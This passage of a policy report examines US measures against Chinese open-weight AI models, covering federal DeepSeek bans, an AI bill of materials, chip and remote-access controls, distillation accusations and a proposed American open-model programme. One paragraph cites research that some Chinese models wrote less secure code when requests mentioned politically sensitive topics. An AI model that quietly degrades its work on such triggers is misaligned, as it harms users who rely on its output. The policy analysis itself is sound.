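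Evans's bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, but none of these proposals had become law by early December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump could still veto a bill, and in September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". But two weeks later he signed an accord stating that it "may make sense" to turn its voluntary steps into law.

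## American measures against Chinese open models

The United States can restrict the use of Chinese models at home, limit the chips and training material their developers get from American companies, and support American alternatives. It can't order a company in Beijing to withhold a model, and it can't delete the copies Americans have already downloaded. Restrictions on use can reduce dependence on China but do little about misuse. Chip controls and action against distillation could give defenders more time, but probably only a few months, because American companies also publish weights.

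### When the developer is out of reach

Open models are harder for a government to block than most foreign products because anyone can download them for free, so border controls and pressure on importers don't work well. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. Hugging Face, an American company, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

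In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairmen think models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

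American officials have several reasons for acting against Chinese open models, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another. One reason is misuse, where someone uses a model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. Another is dependence, where American businesses come to rely on Chinese developers. A third is competition over which country builds the strongest AI and sells it to the rest of the world.

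| Measure | Misuse | Dependence | Competition | Would it lengthen the lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | No effect | Helps a little | Little effect | No |
| Wider bans in contracts and infrastructure | Little effect | Helps | Helps a little | Hardly |
| Listing the models inside a product | Little effect | Helps buyers see it | Little effect | No |
| Chip controls | Helps indirectly | Little effect | Helps | Probably |
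| Action against distillation | Helps indirectly | Little effect | Helps | Probably, by a disputed amount |
| Support for American open models | Could make it worse | Helps | Helps | No, it could shorten it |

### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor were using

The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb says its AI work still runs overwhelmingly on American models.

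DoorDash, the food delivery company, downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It used 25 families of Chinese models for tasks that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and sold it under its own name. Within hours, an outside developer called Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program on his own machine and saw that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The company quickly blocked this method, and a co-founder admitted that it should have disclosed the base model.

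Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, far above the one-third threshold at which the European Commission would normally treat Cursor as the developer of a new model.

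### Why the use is hard to count

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Their use of Chinese models would therefore not appear in spending figures, which is how economists usually measure a country's reliance on a foreign product.

Some customers pay for Chinese models through intermediaries. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, sent 60% of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that such data leave out models that companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen to shop around, so they may use open models more than other businesses do.

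Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The figure shows that Chinese models are popular, but not what share of American business relies on them. A company can download a model once and use it for millions of conversations, while an automated test might download the same file every night and do nothing useful with it.

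### Is this another Huawei?

The comparison with Huawei is weakest on how hard the technology is to remove. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. This is inconvenient, but much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of masts. A downloaded model also keeps working if relations with China break down.

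A company that uses a Chinese open model could lose access to the next version. Moonshot already requires some large businesses to sign a separate agreement, and Beijing's draft export controls would let the government hold back future models. Without new versions, a business that had built its products around Qwen would have to accept an ageing model or switch.

The chairmen also worry about hidden behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system could have hard-to-detect flaws. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted. It also checks that files haven't changed and accepts only secure file formats, because some formats can carry malicious programs alongside the weights. Such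 checks catch an altered file more easily than a subtle weakness in the code a model writes. A ban therefore makes more sense for models used in software that runs a power station than for models used to summarise customer complaints.

### Keeping Chinese models out of government

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. The order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek but exempts national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. Many contractors must make reasonable inquiries into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in government work, and report any use within three business days of finding it. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) reports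 that the order had been in force since 24 July, almost three months before DHS published it.

DHS was worried mainly about data, because DeepSeek stores users' information on servers in China, where the government has broad powers to demand it. That is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's own app, but a copy of the weights on an American server doesn't send anything to DeepSeek by itself. The House chairmen accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces this risk. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, a concern that could apply to a local copy.

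According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to go further and bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on these models. Members of both parties had already introduced a bill in June 2025 to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies.

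These bans are fairly easy to justify where the government is the customer, but a ban on all business use would be harder to justify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that such a ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because the models are freely available online. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that he and Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS thought procurement rules and published security findings would be more workable.

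These measures would do little about misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from American agencies would not have affected the break-ins. A wider ban could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, for example, turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help.

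Bans would also do little to lengthen Chinese models' lag behind the frontier. Chinese developers would lose revenue from some paying customers, but none from companies that use their models for free.

### Listing the models inside a product

A ban on DeepSeek-based tools works only if buyers know which tools those are. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and their origins. A hospital could use it to check whether its software contained a model with a newly discovered flaw, whatever country the model came from.

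The list would depend on suppliers telling the truth. Fynn identified Kimi inside Composer 2 because Cursor had left the model's name exposed, and a more careful company could have hidden it. The rules would also have to define which earlier models a supplier must list. Listing a base model is straightforward, but a model trained partly on another model's answers has no single component that a supplier could identify as coming from that other model.

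The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The requirement is designed to embarrass companies, whereas a bill of materials mainly informs their customers. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert, objected in Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed* that political pressure would override commercial considerations. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but he has a point. A company may drop a cheap and harmless model because customers dislike that it is Chinese.

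### Restricting chips, including rented ones

Chip controls can affect a Chinese developer directly, because its best training chips come from American companies. For years, developers could get around import limits by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting this remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion.

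The restrictions may already be slowing Chinese releases. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. In November The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. Both companies might want Washington or Beijing to believe that the controls hurt, and the effect could fade as Chinese chips improve. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips.

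By the Institute for Progress's estimates, halving the compute available to Chinese developers would put them about three months further behind.

The lag of open models would not necessarily grow by as much, because American companies publish weights too. Even with no Chinese releases, Amazon's Ergo would have limited the increase in the lag on 3 December to 84 days. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but only a small part of the two years in the earlier vaccine example. These figures measure general ability, and the increase could be different for hacking.

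Chip controls also don't affect models that are already public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports the controls mainly to stop an authoritarian government from building more powerful AI than the United States has. He thinks they help against misuse only indirectly.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Preparing for misuse gives a more definite target, since the lag only has to be long enough for defenders to finish their work. If that work includes developing a vaccine, no plausible chip rule would create a long enough lag.

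### Is distillation the main reason the lag is short?

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

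Billions of tokens can make a difference, since about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. The Institute for Progress's estimate also supports the agencies' position, since it implies that ending distillation would double the lag of Chinese models.

But that estimate relies on small student models, and Lambert and Beren doubt that distillation matters so much. GLM-5.3 is some evidence for their view. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score at developing exploits in about two months of further training, even though there should have been little to copy, since closed developers block many requests for advanced hacking. Z.ai may have learned a lot about programming from American models first, in which case both distillation and its own work contributed.

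Chinese developers also get help legally. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Distillation is probably an important reason the lag is short, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main one, so calling it "the core" seems too strong.

Distillation is also hard to stop. Anthropic bans accounts it catches distilling its models, but it often can't identify them until they have taken a lot, according to PPC Land. Many of the accounts are fake, and new ones replace them. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation. By mid-November the administration had not imposed any for that reason. Sanctions might discourage future distillation, but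 they can't remove the capabilities a published model has already gained from it.

Chinese defenders of distillation accuse Americans of hypocrisy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a Chinese statement alleging that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too. American critics make a related complaint about Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Both complaints make it harder for Washington to persuade other countries to treat distillation as theft, though neither affects how much distillation shortens the lag.

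### Building an American alternative

The chairmen's most ambitious proposal is a national programme for American open-weight models. The government would offer developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, and would buy their models. It would also give developers legal access to leading American closed models for training, so American companies could do, with permission, some of what the report condemns Chinese companies for doing. Uren likes the idea and expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it.

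Better American open models are probably the best remedy for dependence on Chinese ones. Companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, good and easy to customise, while American models accessed through their developers' services could cost up to 30 times as much per token. In a ranking the committees used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A ban without a good replacement would leave businesses paying more for the same work.

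The proposal could increase the risk of misuse, because a criminal can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one. If the programme brought American open models to within two months of the frontier, defenders would have less time to prepare than they have now, even if chip controls had pushed Chinese developers nine months behind. The House report therefore recommends some measures that would lengthen the lag between frontier and open models and another that could shorten it.

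The programme would have one safety advantage, because American developers are subject to American law. The government could make public computing power conditional on tests of how dangerous a model becomes after hostile fine-tuning. It could also require the developer to withhold the weights if the results were bad.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Technology companies and Anthropic had argued over many of these measures in July. On 20 July, Axios reported that the administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. One idea was to let American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. According to PPC Land, officials who worried about innovation had stopped each attempt, but the rise of Kimi had strengthened the case for restrictions.

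The industry letter against premature restrictions appeared four days later, with 77 signatories at first and 235 by early August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organised it, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* credits Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The signatories praised open models and argued that closed ones aren't inherently safe, because people can break into or misuse them, they can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked for targeted legal remedies against theft.

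Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

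His argument about bans is convincing on misuse, but it doesn't answer the House chairmen's worry about dependence, which a ban on business use would reduce. He considers dependence less serious than the danger of an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, and he points out that such a government wouldn't need to publish its weights. The committees found some evidence for that concern. IANS reports that the Chinese military, for one of its projects, requested an offline network running four Chinese companies' models. The companies could have supplied those models privately even if they had never released them.

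Both sides had money at stake. Besides Nvidia, the signatories included DoorDash, which saves money by using Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who believes that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". DoorDash's precautions suggest that he exaggerates, but the company is under investigation and has an incentive to describe its security favorably.

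Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was worth $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. It didn't ask for a ban, but chip controls and action against distillation would also weaken its cheapest rivals. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they also make their money from closed models.

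Of Amodei's three measures, mandatory testing deals most directly with misuse. It would exempt less capable models from universities and start-ups, and would lengthen the lag only if regulators delayed or blocked models that failed. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, so Beijing would have to take part. He thinks Beijing might cooperate against biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. Without its cooperation, an American testing law could hold back Amazon's next open model while Moonshot published a more capable one.
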